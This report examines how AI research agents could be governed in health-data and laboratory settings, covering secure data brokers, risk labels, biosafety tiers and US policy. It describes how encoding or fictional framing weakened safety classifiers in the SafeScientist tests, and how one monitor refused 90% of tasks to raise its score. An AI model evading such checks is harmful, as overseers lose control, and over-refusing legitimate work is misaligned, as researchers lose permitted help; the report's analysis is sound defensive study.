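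A project counts as safe if reviewers consider it appropriate. Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* describes an independent board that reviews every project and approves only research for the public good. If an agent can change its research question overnight, the board also needs to specify in its approval which changes require another review.

The "safe people" test fits agents worst. Data holders check researchers' identities and institutions, and can ban people who break the rules. An agent has no career that a ban could damage, so a named researcher has to answer for what it does. The data holder also needs evidence about the agent itself, and new evidence when the laboratory switches models.

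Many commercial agents run on their supplier's servers, so anything they read leaves the safe setting, even if nobody downloads a file. *Agentic coding without the cloud* lists three alternatives: running a downloadable model locally, showing a cloud model only artificial records or descriptions of the data, and using a model on approved secure servers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that outside agents send research plans to the data holder, whose own certified agents would carry them out. The data would stay with the holder, but the outside researchers would have to trust the holder's agents to carry out their plans correctly.

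### Checking results before release

Safe outputs are results that do not reveal anything about an individual. At Our Future Health, staff manually check each file a researcher wants to take out of the environment, a step known as an airlock. This is manageable when a researcher wants a few tables at the end of a project. An agent on an outside server would need a check after almost every step, because it uses each result to choose the next analysis. Keeping the agent inside the environment and checking only its final results is much more practical.

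Results that are safe separately can also, when combined, reveal a person's data. Suppose an agent asks for the average blood pressure of 100 people and gets 130. It then asks about the same group without one member and gets 129.5. The omitted person's blood pressure is 100 × 130 − 99 × 129.5, or 179.5. A checker who sees only the second average has no reason to block it. Agents make this more likely, even by accident, because they can run thousands of overlapping queries. The checker therefore needs a record of earlier results and a rule against comparing groups that are nearly the same.

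Trained models need a different check because they can retain traces of their training records. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) sort AI projects by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. Their framework also includes trying to extract data from a model before it leaves the environment.

### A hypertension study at a Taiwanese hospital

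Huang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *NVAITC AI Scientist*, tested an agent on protected records at China Medical University Hospital in Taiwan. The chip company NVIDIA built the system with the hospital. The agent ran a genome-wide association study of 286,422 people to look for genetic variants that are more common in people with high blood pressure. The participants had given written consent, and the hospital's ethics committee had approved the protocol.

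The agent, NemoClaw, used a language model on local servers and had no direct access to the records. It sent each request to a broker, a separate program that ran the database queries and statistics inside the hospital's protected systems and sent back summaries. NemoClaw could see the tables' structure, row counts, numerical summaries, error reports and plots, but not individual rows, patient identifiers or doctors' notes. The system also blocked each outside network connection until a team member approved it.

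Team members approved the query plans and the launch of each analysis. The broker applied a standing rule that allowed only summaries to go back to the agent. The researchers running the study reviewed the agent's work before any publication, but Huang and colleagues describe no independent check. They also do not mention a minimum group size, a common protection against revealing individuals.

The main difficulty was deciding who had high blood pressure. NemoClaw first used blood-pressure readings, while the hospital's specialists used diagnoses and prescriptions. The agent counted 3,950 people as cases whom the specialists had counted as healthy. Of these, 2,911 had readings above the usual threshold, but only 125 had a record of blood-pressure medication. The team told the agent to remove the disputed cases without medication and run the study again. The new analysis found the same well-known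 genetic regions as the specialists' analysis, and no new ones.

This is encouraging evidence that an agent can do useful work without seeing individual records. People noticed and resolved the disagreement, and the agent could run the extra checks through the broker.

The published numbers are inconsistent, however. Huang and colleagues report 109,782 cases and 176,640 controls under the specialists' definition, but their table comparing the two sets of labels gives those totals for the agent's labels before the correction. The totals they give after the correction, 81,076 and 148,513, match the numbers of people in the same table who had no specialist label. This may be only a reporting error, but it leaves unclear how independent the comparison was. Readers outside the hospital cannot check because the records are closed.

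The study also did not test how secure the boundary was. Huang and colleagues report no attempt to extract a person's record through misleading instructions or overlapping queries like those in the blood-pressure example. The team instructed the agent through Telegram, a commercial messaging service, so the agent's replies could have leaked anything the broker had shown it. The study covered one hospital, and the time savings it mentions come from informal observation.

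### Current rules on AI and controlled data

Researchers can use controlled-access genetic data only after approval. In *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) explicitly prohibits sharing such data with public generative AI tools, through prompts or any other interface. NIH treats such sharing as passing the data to an outsider.

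The rule also covers models. Approved researchers may train a generative model on the data if NIH has approved that use. They may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project closes. These terms apply until NIH issues further guidance. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH asked researchers how to prevent leaks without holding back innovation.

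The ban on public tools seems to cover a cloud-based agent that opens a protected file just to fix its formatting, even if the researcher never pastes any data into a chat. It is less clear whether the notice covers an agent's memory, because it mentions models and their parameters but not the notes and routines that an agent saves. NemoClaw carried skills and settings from one project to the next. This is harmless if they contain only methods, but saved results could remain after the permission to hold the data ends.

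NIH (2025) has also proposed a broader policy that would require controlled access for 11 types of human data, including genetic, health and financial data. Repositories would have to review requests in advance and verify each requester's identity. User registration alone would not be enough. The policy was still a draft in late November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes.

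The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets out how holders should make genetic data available to approved users. In *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, summarises the approach as secure environments, controls on international access, and protections based on the Five Safes.

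### When the stated purpose is not the real one

A label can be compared only with what an applicant writes on a form, so someone who planned to sell the melanoma data could have submitted the same project description as the university team.

In April 2026, three listings offering UK Biobank data appeared on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank linked all three to approved projects. In two of those projects, according to the lead researchers, someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. The German broadcaster DW quoted a British minister as saying that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The data did not include names or contact details, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought them.

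A data-use label would not have stopped these exports because the projects were formally legitimate. A passport would not have helped much either, since anyone using a colleague's account would probably have had the colleague's visas too. UK Biobank's policy and technical controls restricted downloads of participants' data, but researchers could still download their results, and no system checked those files for individual records.

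An output check can block such a file regardless of why someone wants it. In *UKB-RAP*, a notice to researchers, UK Biobank planned to reopen gradually from September, with no downloads at first, then limited manual checks, and automated checks by early 2027. *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* also describes controls on uploads from untrusted sources, which could help keep misleading instructions away from agents. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November that UK Biobank would also vet researchers and institutions more thoroughly and monitor more actively for violations.

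Output checks may not prevent a repeat of the incident, although the Oversight Committee says they should make one impossible. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the data before exporting them, and a determined insider could disguise records as results. The checks also do not cover copies that researchers downloaded before UK Biobank moved most work onto its platform in 2024. For those, the committee recommends confirming deletion and auditing the results.

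Output checks also don't help when the research itself is the misuse. A team could get approval for a heart study, use the data for something the volunteers never agreed to, and export only anonymous averages. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the British patient-privacy group medConfidential, complains that some people treat AI as an excuse to disregard patients' wishes. To detect such misuse, a data holder has to look at the analyses themselves. A broker like the one in Taiwan makes that easier because every request passes through it, so the holder can compare requests with the approved purpose.

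## Risk labels that set the safeguards for a piece of work

Under risk labelling, someone classifies each piece of work by hazard before it starts. The class determines which permissions the agent gets, who reviews the plan and what containment the work needs. A data-use label doesn't cover this hazard because it shows only what volunteers agreed to. A team may have full consent for its data and still plan to work with a dangerous pathogen.

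The main reason to classify work first is that most research is harmless. A laboratory that gives every plan the same scrutiny will overload its reviewers or teach them to skim. Sorting the work first lets agents run routine studies with light checks while safety staff concentrate on the few studies that need them. Researchers also know in advance what a study will require. Classification also suits software, since a program that cannot judge whether an experiment is sensible can still look up its class and load the matching list of allowed methods and limits.

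In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) recommend risk-tiered biosafety rules for all American laboratories, including cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. They expect clear tiers for biological data to help innovation as well as security, because inconsistent restrictions already hinder useful research.

The weak point is the first step. If a hazardous study gets a low label, it also gets light checks at every later stage.

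### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biologists have used two sets of labels for decades. One set, the risk groups, describes organisms. In the American version, group 1 organisms do not make healthy adults ill, and group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 organisms cause serious or lethal disease that doctors may be able to treat or prevent. Group 4 organisms also cause serious or lethal disease, but there is usually no treatment or vaccine.

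A biosafety level describes the room, equipment and working practices. Level 1 is an open bench with ordinary laboratory hygiene. Level 2 adds restricted access, and safety cabinets for steps that could splash or create airborne droplets. Level 3 adds controlled airflow and moves all open handling into cabinets. Level 4 adds full-body suits or sealed cabinets in an isolated area.

An organism's risk group and the biosafety level for working with it often match, but they don't have to. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is in risk group 3. American guidance recommends level 3 for growing it, but allows level 2 for some handling of patient samples if the handling creates no airborne droplets. The World Health Organization moved further from fixed pairings in its 2020 laboratory manual by asking laboratories to assess the procedure, equipment and staff along with the organism.

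A material's risk label does not cover the risks of the procedure. This matters more when an agent runs the work. Software that assigns a containment level by organism will give the same level after the agent switches from diluting a sample to growing it. A biosafety officer would probably notice the switch, but the software needs a rule to reclassify the work when the procedure changes.

Chemistry has the same problem. Bottles carry symbols and warnings from the Globally Harmonized System, an international scheme for classifying chemicals. Training slides from UNITAR, the United Nations' training institute, point out that this system describes hazards, meaning the harm a substance can do. The risk also depends on how much of it people use and how they use it.

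In the Toronto dye experiment, each well held 0.2 millilitres of liquid with about 0.2 milligrams of the starting material. At a thousand times the volume, the bottles would carry the same labels, but the reaction would lose heat much more slowly and a spill would be far more serious.

### What a label can describe

A task label is the most direct way to catch a harmful aim because it covers what someone wants to achieve, but it relies on an honest and complete description of the task. Material labels are easier to check, because an organism or chemical has a fixed identity that software can look up, but they leave out the procedure.

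Labels on datasets matter when someone could learn something dangerous from the data or use them to train a model to do something dangerous. Tools can have labels too. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) assigns risk levels to AI tools for biology, which help determine how closely a supplier should check its users. A tool's label reflects the worst that someone could do with it, so it will seem too strict to most users.

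The degree of autonomy is the least familiar thing to label. The Toronto team plans to let its agent choose which reactions to prepare. The chemicals and the instrument could stay the same, but a mistake by the agent would then create a new mixture instead of a wasted measurement. A label for autonomy could record how many steps the agent takes between human checks and whether anyone can undo them.

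Even with all five labels, the risk can depend on the surroundings. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a test of laboratory safety for AI systems that work with images, gives each item separate grades for the operation and for safety. In one item, the instruction is to take a measuring cylinder off a rack, but the expected response is to refuse and raise an alert because the sink area is cluttered and may be wet. One of the item's questions concerns a bottle whose contents may explode if shaken, a hazard that can't be inferred from the instruction.

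A laboratory also has to decide how to combine its labels. It could give the whole study one grade, equal to the highest of the five. Or it could let each label bring its own safeguards and apply all of them:

*S* = *S*(task) ∪ *S*(material) ∪ *S*(dataset) ∪ *S*(tool) ∪ *S*(autonomy)

Here *S* is the full set of safeguards and ∪ means "together with". A single grade is easier to remember, but unlike separate safeguards, it would put a study's public data on a locked server because the study uses a corrosive acid. Neither method catches a danger that appears only when harmless steps are combined, like the sequence that *SciTrace* (2026) blocked after another checker had passed each step.

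### A yeast study through the table

The Chalmers yeast study is a convenient example because it was harmless and its plan changed. One experiment used caffeine, and a later follow-up used formic acid, which is corrosive when concentrated. The labels and safeguards below are invented for these two real experiments.

| What is labelled | Caffeine experiment | Safeguards | Change for the formic acid experiment |
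|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine growth measurement | A person reads the plan | None |
| Organism | Baker's yeast, risk group 1 | Biosafety level 1 | None |
| Chemicals | Dilute caffeine, low hazard | Gloves, eye protection and a list of allowed concentrations | A trained person dilutes the acid in a fume hood, and the software caps the strength the robot may handle |
| Dataset | Public yeast databases | None | None |
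| Tool | Pipetting robot and mass spectrometer | Approved methods only | Someone confirms that the robot's parts tolerate the acid |
| Autonomy | The agent plans and machines carry out the work | One approval for each plan | A new approval, because the chemical label has changed |

The follow-up uses the same yeast, robot and data, but the acid changes three of the six rows. A laboratory that had labelled the project once, as "yeast, level 1", would have missed the change. The software therefore has to compare each new plan with the labels on the old one. This comparison is easy when the change is a chemical on a stock list and harder when it is the aim of the study.

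If the agent proposed adding patients' genetic records, only the dataset row would have to change at first. The laboratory would need a secure research environment and proof of consent, but it could keep the yeast in the same room.

### Biosecurity data levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for new data about pathogens. A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn from it.

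| Level | Kind of data, in general terms | Access | Examples of technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed | Access logs, limits on download volume, a record of the user's purpose |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden identifiers that help trace leaks |
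| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approved uses only | Secure research environment, decoy records that reveal intruders |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced traits | Users screened in advance | All of the above, plus facial recognition |

The name is modeled on biosafety levels, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the scales are otherwise unrelated, so data at BDL-3 need not come from an experiment at biosafety level 3.

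The case for labelling data rests on evidence that training data affect what biological models can do. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, did poorly on human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms. When researchers later trained it on some of the missing sequences, it predicted other human viruses better. These results are good evidence that viral data matter, but they do not show that the five tiers are in the right order.

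The higher tiers are based on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, the lower tiers will be too permissive and the framework will need revising.

An agent could also move data between tiers. Sequences alone may fall under BDL-1, while the same sequences with measured effects attached can belong in BDL-3. An agent that matches sequences to published measurements may therefore create a more restricted dataset than any it was given. Bloomfield and colleagues want the lead researcher to classify data before collecting them, and a committee to review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. If an agent is used, someone would also have to classify the datasets it produces.

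The proposal has more support in principle than in detail. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues, they endorsed data controls, a broader idea that is easier to agree on.

### Chemical hazards before approval

Chemistry agents have had hazard screens for several years. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes how ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, uses a safety tool to review users' requests so that it doesn't help make hazardous chemicals. Another system, CLAIRify, restricts the order of steps in a synthesis.

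El Agente Seguro, a chemical safety agent, could provide the hazard assessment missing in Toronto. A group including several of the Toronto researchers introduced the agent in June 2026. Liu and colleagues suggest running it before a researcher approves the campaign limits.

Assessing the design before approval is sensible because the safety agent could examine all of it, while a check at the instrument would be based on only one well. The researcher could also read the assessment while deciding on the limits, and leave out the strongest mixtures if they looked dangerous.

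The assessment works as a risk label only if the software connects it to a rule. For example, a rule could remove wells from the allowed list or require a second approver for a given hazard class. A warning on the approval card helps only if the researcher reads it. Connecting the two systems is still a proposal, so the Toronto campaign provides no evidence on how well it would work.

Timing the risk assessment will become harder once the agent chooses the reactions, because an assessment made before the campaign covers only the reactions planned by then. The researcher could approve a defined family of reactions and have the software request a new assessment whenever the agent proposes a reaction outside it.

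### SafeScientist and its test set

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeScientist*, built a research agent that checks for risk at four stages: when it takes a request, when several AI agents discuss ideas, when it uses tools and when it writes a paper.

1. A prompt monitor screens the request. It combines LLaMA-Guard, an existing AI model for detecting harmful text, with SafeChecker, which assesses 17 categories of risk and answers "pass", "warning" or "reject". A warning means that the research is risky but still worth exploring.
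2. While the agents discuss ideas, another agent watches for harmful suggestions and steps in to correct them.
3. A tool monitor checks how the agent sets up simulated scientific equipment.
4. An ethics reviewer checks the paper against the standards of major AI conferences before the system releases it.

To test the system, the team created SciSafetyBench. It has 240 research tasks from physics, chemistry, biology, materials science, information science and medicine, with ten tasks for each combination of field and risk type. The four risk types are:

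- open malice, where the user plainly asks for something harmful
- hidden or indirect harm, where an academic or fictional framing conceals a harmful aim
- unintended consequences, where the user means well but the result could do damage
- inherent danger, where the task is legitimate but carrying it out is hazardous, such as work with infectious patients

A second part has 120 tasks for 30 scientific tools. Each tool is a function with settings, such as a reactor's temperature, and rules about which settings are unsafe. AI models drafted both sets of tasks, and human experts reviewed them.

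The risk types are useful as labels because they call for different safeguards. Open malice justifies refusal, while inherently dangerous work calls for training, equipment and containment, since a hospital cannot stop studying infectious patients. A classifier that can only accept or refuse cannot make this distinction.

The main comparison used only 20 biology tasks, and an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored the safety of each result on a scale up to 5. Two earlier research agents, AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, both averaged 2.45. Without its prompt monitor, SafeScientist refused no tasks and averaged 3.30, which is the 35% improvement that Zhu and colleagues report. With SafeChecker switched on, it averaged 4.83 but refused 90% of the tasks.

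Every refusal automatically scored 5, so the eighteen refusals contributed 90 points to a total of about 96.6. The two tasks that went ahead scored about 6.6 together, or 3.3 each, the same as the average without the prompt monitor. SafeChecker therefore raised the score by refusing work, with no sign that it made the remaining work safer. The claim that quality did not suffer is also based on only two papers for this version, because the team left refused tasks out of the quality scores.

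The system refused 90% of these risky tasks, almost certainly including some that a good labelling scheme would have allowed with safeguards. The team drew its sample from 40 biology tasks, and in half of those the user means no harm.

The scores also call for caution because the judge, GPT-4o, was the research agent's default model, and the team wrote similar instructions for the judge and the system's ethics reviewer. A high score may partly reflect output shaped to fit the judge's criteria. The caption of one table, on hostile agents in the discussion, still describes the values as placeholders, so they are best ignored.

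The tool tests relied on fixed rules and some human checks, which makes them easier to trust. When users gave malicious instructions, the monitor raised the share of safe tool calls from 5.8% to 47.5%. For well-meaning users, the share rose only from 43.3% to 50.0%. Half of the calls for well-meaning users therefore still broke a safety rule, and a label for malicious intent would have missed them.

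These scores are a poor guide to how an agent would behave today, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable. Newer work tests narrower skills. *Chemist Eye* (2026) describes a system that uses cameras to monitor a self-driving laboratory with three mobile robots. Its performance at spotting possible hazards reached 88%. This is encouraging for visible dangers, such as a person without protective equipment, but a camera cannot classify the purpose of a study.

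### Whether labellers agree

A label is useful only if different people would assign the same one. Data access committees have disagreed over the meaning of "commercial use", and hazard labels often rely on vaguer wording. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American dual-use policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. They want objective rules that leave little room for local judgement.

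However, their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all refer to data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system something. They call the tiers preliminary and propose an independent board to specify the virus families, data types and quantities for each. Until someone does that, two careful researchers could easily put the same dataset in different tiers.

Different institutions may also draw up different scales. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn that uneven tiers could restrict low-risk data too much and high-risk data too little. They recommend national criteria, which would give everyone the same definitions. People might still apply those definitions differently, and few studies appear to have directly measured how much experts agree on hazard labels.

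For AI classifiers, the SafeScientist results allow a rough calculation. On the plain versions of the tasks, LLaMA-Guard flagged 79.2% and SafeChecker 84.2%. Together they flagged 86.7%. If the combined monitor flags a task whenever either classifier does, the two gave the same answer on about 90% of tasks. But two classifiers that flag this many tasks would agree on about 70% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

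*κ* = (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.67

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. So the two agreed fairly well when the requests were in plain English.

The team also disguised the requests. When it wrote them in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, the same calculation gives a kappa of about zero. The combined monitor refused only 53.8% of the Base64 requests and 67.9% of those translated into Sindhi, but all of those wrapped in layers of fiction. The hazard was the same each time, so the classifiers were reacting partly to the wording. Current models may handle these disguises much better, but a laboratory can run the same test by submitting one plan in several wordings and counting how often the label changes.

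Agreement with an expert is a better test than agreement between two programs, if the expert's label is reliable. *ChemTriage* (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, uses language models to review synthesis plans for safety and feasibility before anyone carries them out. Its benchmark compares the models' decisions with reference actions that went through human chemistry review. According to the paper, one team member curated and validated those actions. Having a second chemist label the same plans independently would show how much people normally disagree, and therefore how much disagreement to expect from a model.

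### Work that fits no category

Research often involves things that nobody has classified by risk. Stuart (2023), in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments*, notes that laboratory work is often novel and that the papers chemists use to plan it describe the risks poorly. An agent that learns procedures from those papers will have the same gaps in its knowledge of the risks.

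Rubino and Colosio (2025) call the risk models used for chemical plants "totally inadequate" for laboratories. They explain that these models suit repetitive work with large amounts of a few well-understood substances, while laboratory workers use tiny amounts of many chemicals, some poorly understood, in tasks they may never repeat.

One partial answer is to compare a new substance with similar ones that toxicologists have already tested, a method called read-across. The *O-QT assistant* uses several AI agents to do this with an established international toolbox, because interpreting the toolbox's results by hand takes a lot of expert time. Read-across can give a new compound a provisional label, but it works less well for an entirely new class of compounds, where there may be nothing similar to compare with.

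The software then needs a default label for cases where information is missing. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) sets a permissive one. Its classifier must answer "non-hazardous" unless the scene description explicitly includes a safety failure, and it must not infer a hazard from missing information. This is reasonable for a camera that checks a room repeatedly, because staff would ignore it if it constantly raised false alarms. It would be a poor rule for classifying a new experiment, where missing information is often the main warning sign. Chemists traditionally use the opposite default and treat an unknown substance as toxic.

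The right default depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose an unnecessary review costs *c*, a missed hazard costs *m*, and the chance that the work is hazardous is *p*. Sending the work to a reviewer is worthwhile when:

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

If missing a hazard is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the software should refer any work with more than a 1% chance of being hazardous. For novel work, nobody knows that chance well enough to be sure it is below 1%. A separate "unclassified" label is therefore safer than forcing the work into the nearest category. Plans with this label could go to a person for review, with only a small first experiment allowed, and the results would help to set a proper label.

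A cautious default can also do harm. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the biosecurity data levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. A new human virus could easily fall into a high tier just when scientists everywhere need the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. Someone would still have to recognise the outbreak and change the label quickly, and the data needed to recognise it might be restricted at first.

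## Review by ethics boards, biosafety committees and dual-use rules

Someone must have the authority to assign a hazard label, change it, and stop the work if the label is wrong. Universities and hospitals already give that authority to committees that review research on people, animals and dangerous organisms. Some people would extend these committees' work to AI research agents, because a new body would first have to acquire the same powers.

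### The case for existing committees

A committee looks at the whole project. The Toronto software could check whether well E4 was on the approved list, but a committee can ask why anyone needs the measurement, who could get hurt and whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. It can demand changes or refuse approval, and scientists who ignore it risk losing their funding.

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue broadly for this approach in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. Several of them built Denario, a system of cooperating agents for research done on computers. The group expects people to develop AI scientists in any case, and argues that scientific institutions have to change at the same time. They compare this with cars, which came into wide use with the help of traffic codes and driving licences.

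Two of Jimenez and colleagues' recommendations concern review. Under the first, agents with access to biological design, chemistry, automated experiments or hacking tools might have to pass an evaluation before use, work with restricted capabilities and keep logs comparable to those in biosafety. The second would require a person to authorise, on the record, any physical experiment that an AI initiates and any irreversible action. They suggest that cloud laboratories and ethics boards adopt this second rule as a minimum.

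Ethics boards are an odd choice for that job because they review research on people, and neither the yeast study nor the Toronto campaign needed one. A biosafety committee or a laboratory safety office would fit better. The rule also doesn't define what counts as one experiment, so the Toronto work could count as one campaign or as 20 separate injections. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how authorisation should work in a real laboratory. They also warn that peer review cannot handle large numbers of machine-written papers, and committees could face the same problem with machine-written protocols.

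In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents and errors. They expect AI to increase the amount of biological work and to bring in what they call "gray zone" actors: poorly funded laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers without safety staff, whose aims are harmless or unclear.

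The expected number of laboratory accidents is the number of experiments multiplied by the accident rate per experiment. If agents triple the number of experiments, the accident rate has to fall by two-thirds to keep the expected total level. Robots may well lower the rate, because they don't get tired or prick themselves with needles, but inexperienced users may raise it. It is hard to know which effect will be larger until laboratories report AI-related accidents consistently.

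One of GovAI's four priorities is to create a registry of such accidents and near misses. The others are to require a biosafety certificate for access to high-risk AI biology tools, to have insurers, funders and investors consider safety standards, and to write containment standards for self-driving laboratories. The containment standards would include stop conditions, which are signs that an experiment should pause for review.

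### What the committees review and what they can order

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains the agency's draft biosafety policy, calls ethics boards, animal-care committees and biosafety committees the "three foundational pillars" of oversight inside institutions. Different conditions trigger review by each body.

In the United States, ethics boards mostly work under federal regulations called the Common Rule. A project needs review if researchers interact with living people or use information that identifies them. The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it. It can also suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or unexpectedly causes serious harm. Some low-risk studies are exempt, and others go to a single reviewer, who can approve a study but must leave any rejection to the full board.

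An agent could make ethics review necessary halfway through a project. Records without names usually fall outside the Common Rule as long as the researcher can't readily work out whose they are. An agent that combines several such datasets may make it easy to identify the people in them. The project would then need a review that nobody had applied for, because it did not legally involve human participants when it began.

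Under the Common Rule, ethics boards also should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board could therefore approve a study that is safe for its volunteers even if the results would help someone build a weapon, so dual-use research needs a separate review.

Animal-care committees review experiments on live vertebrates at institutions funded by American public health agencies. The Animal Welfare Act extends committee review to many private laboratories but excludes mice and rats bred for research. The committees inspect animal facilities every six months, must approve significant changes to a protocol and can suspend work. An agent that adjusts a drug dose after each night's results would need the committee to approve a dose range in advance, much like the campaign limits in Toronto.

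Biosafety committees decide which containment level a project needs and whether the laboratory can provide it. The current NIH Guidelines apply to projects that use recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA. Natural pathogens can fall outside the Guidelines even when they are more dangerous than the modified organisms the Guidelines cover. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, supports applying the rules based on risk rather than technique.

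None of these triggers refers to autonomy. When a laboratory hands an approved protocol to an agent, the committee has to review the protocol again only if the handover changes the risks the committee assessed.

### The July 2026 policy on high-risk biology

On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. The new policy uses a definition based on risk instead of lists of named biological agents.

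Federal agencies may no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research". This is work with a biological agent that could cause serious harm to society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccine protection against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
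- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Agencies may fund research that could lead to one of these outcomes, but only after an independent body finds that the research does not meet the definition. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions or people of concern anywhere outside the United States. Other risky work abroad needs a risk assessment.

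A federally funded project with the potential for dangerous results goes through five steps:

1. The lead researcher compares the proposal with the definitions and confirms the conclusion in writing.
2. If the work might qualify, the researcher and an institutional panel prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The panel needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they add a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
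4. The independent body makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. It can take 30 days in a public health emergency or for national security.
5. After the award, the institutional panel checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

"Independent" here means independent of the researcher and the institution. Federal agencies set up the body, and its members include government officials.

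If research might at any point meet the definition of dangerous, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that fail to recognise or report such work can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant terms will also tie compliance to payment under the law against defrauding the government. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work does not meet the definition.

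The penalty for failing to *recognise* dangerous work matters most for agents. An agent could produce a worrying result at two in the morning and carry on to the next experiment, while the researcher responsible for stopping the work may not read the result until nine. A laboratory with stop conditions in its software would be much better placed to comply than one that relies on someone reading the log.

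Agencies have been slow to explain how the policy will work. The policy gave them 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions, and 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to adopt their own rules. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also reported that implementation was due in mid-November. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said only that the agency was working with the rest of government on implementation. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed potential gain-of-function projects as paused until NIH set its own requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, mentions no agency guidance either. It is unclear whether any agency met the November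 deadline.

### The NIH draft biosafety policy

NIH's draft, published on 19 August 2026, would replace the Guidelines with rules for all biohazards that could affect human health, including natural pathogens, genetically modified cells and organisms, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease). It would no longer cover genetically modified plants.

If a university takes any NIH money, the draft would require its biosafety committee to oversee all of its research of this kind, including projects that a company pays for. The university would also need NIH to approve a written assurance that it will comply, and would have to renew that assurance at least every four years.

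Research would fall into three tiers of review. NIH and the local committee would both have to approve work with new, emerging or animal-derived agents that have no established containment level. They would also decide on first requests to handle the two most dangerous risk groups at lower containment. The full committee would review work with natural pathogens in those groups and most genetically modified organisms. A single member or a small group could approve less risky work, such as experiments with natural risk group 2 organisms, modified risk group 1 organisms or well-understood cell lines.

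The lightest tier is new, since the current Guidelines do not allow one member to approve research for the committee (NIH, 2026). Under the draft, a study like the one at Chalmers would need no biosafety review if it used ordinary baker's yeast, because natural risk group 1 organisms are exempt. If the yeast were genetically modified, one committee member could approve the study. This would give committees more time for difficult cases, and they will need that time if agents start producing many more proposals.

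Public comments closed on 19 October. NIH planned to publish a final policy in autumn 2026, according to its slides from a public meeting, *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026). The policy would take effect six months after publication, so it cannot bind any laboratory before spring 2027. Until then, the Guidelines remain in force.

### How the two texts treat AI

Neither document contains rules for agents that run experiments. The few lines on AI and computing concern organisms that software helps to design.

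The July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers use it to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the design in a laboratory.

A person usually needs weeks to get from a design to an experiment, but an agent with access to a DNA supplier and an automated laboratory might need only a couple of tool calls. The first call that would produce physical material from the design is therefore a sensible enforcement point. Software could hold that call until the researcher has compared the design with the seven outcomes.

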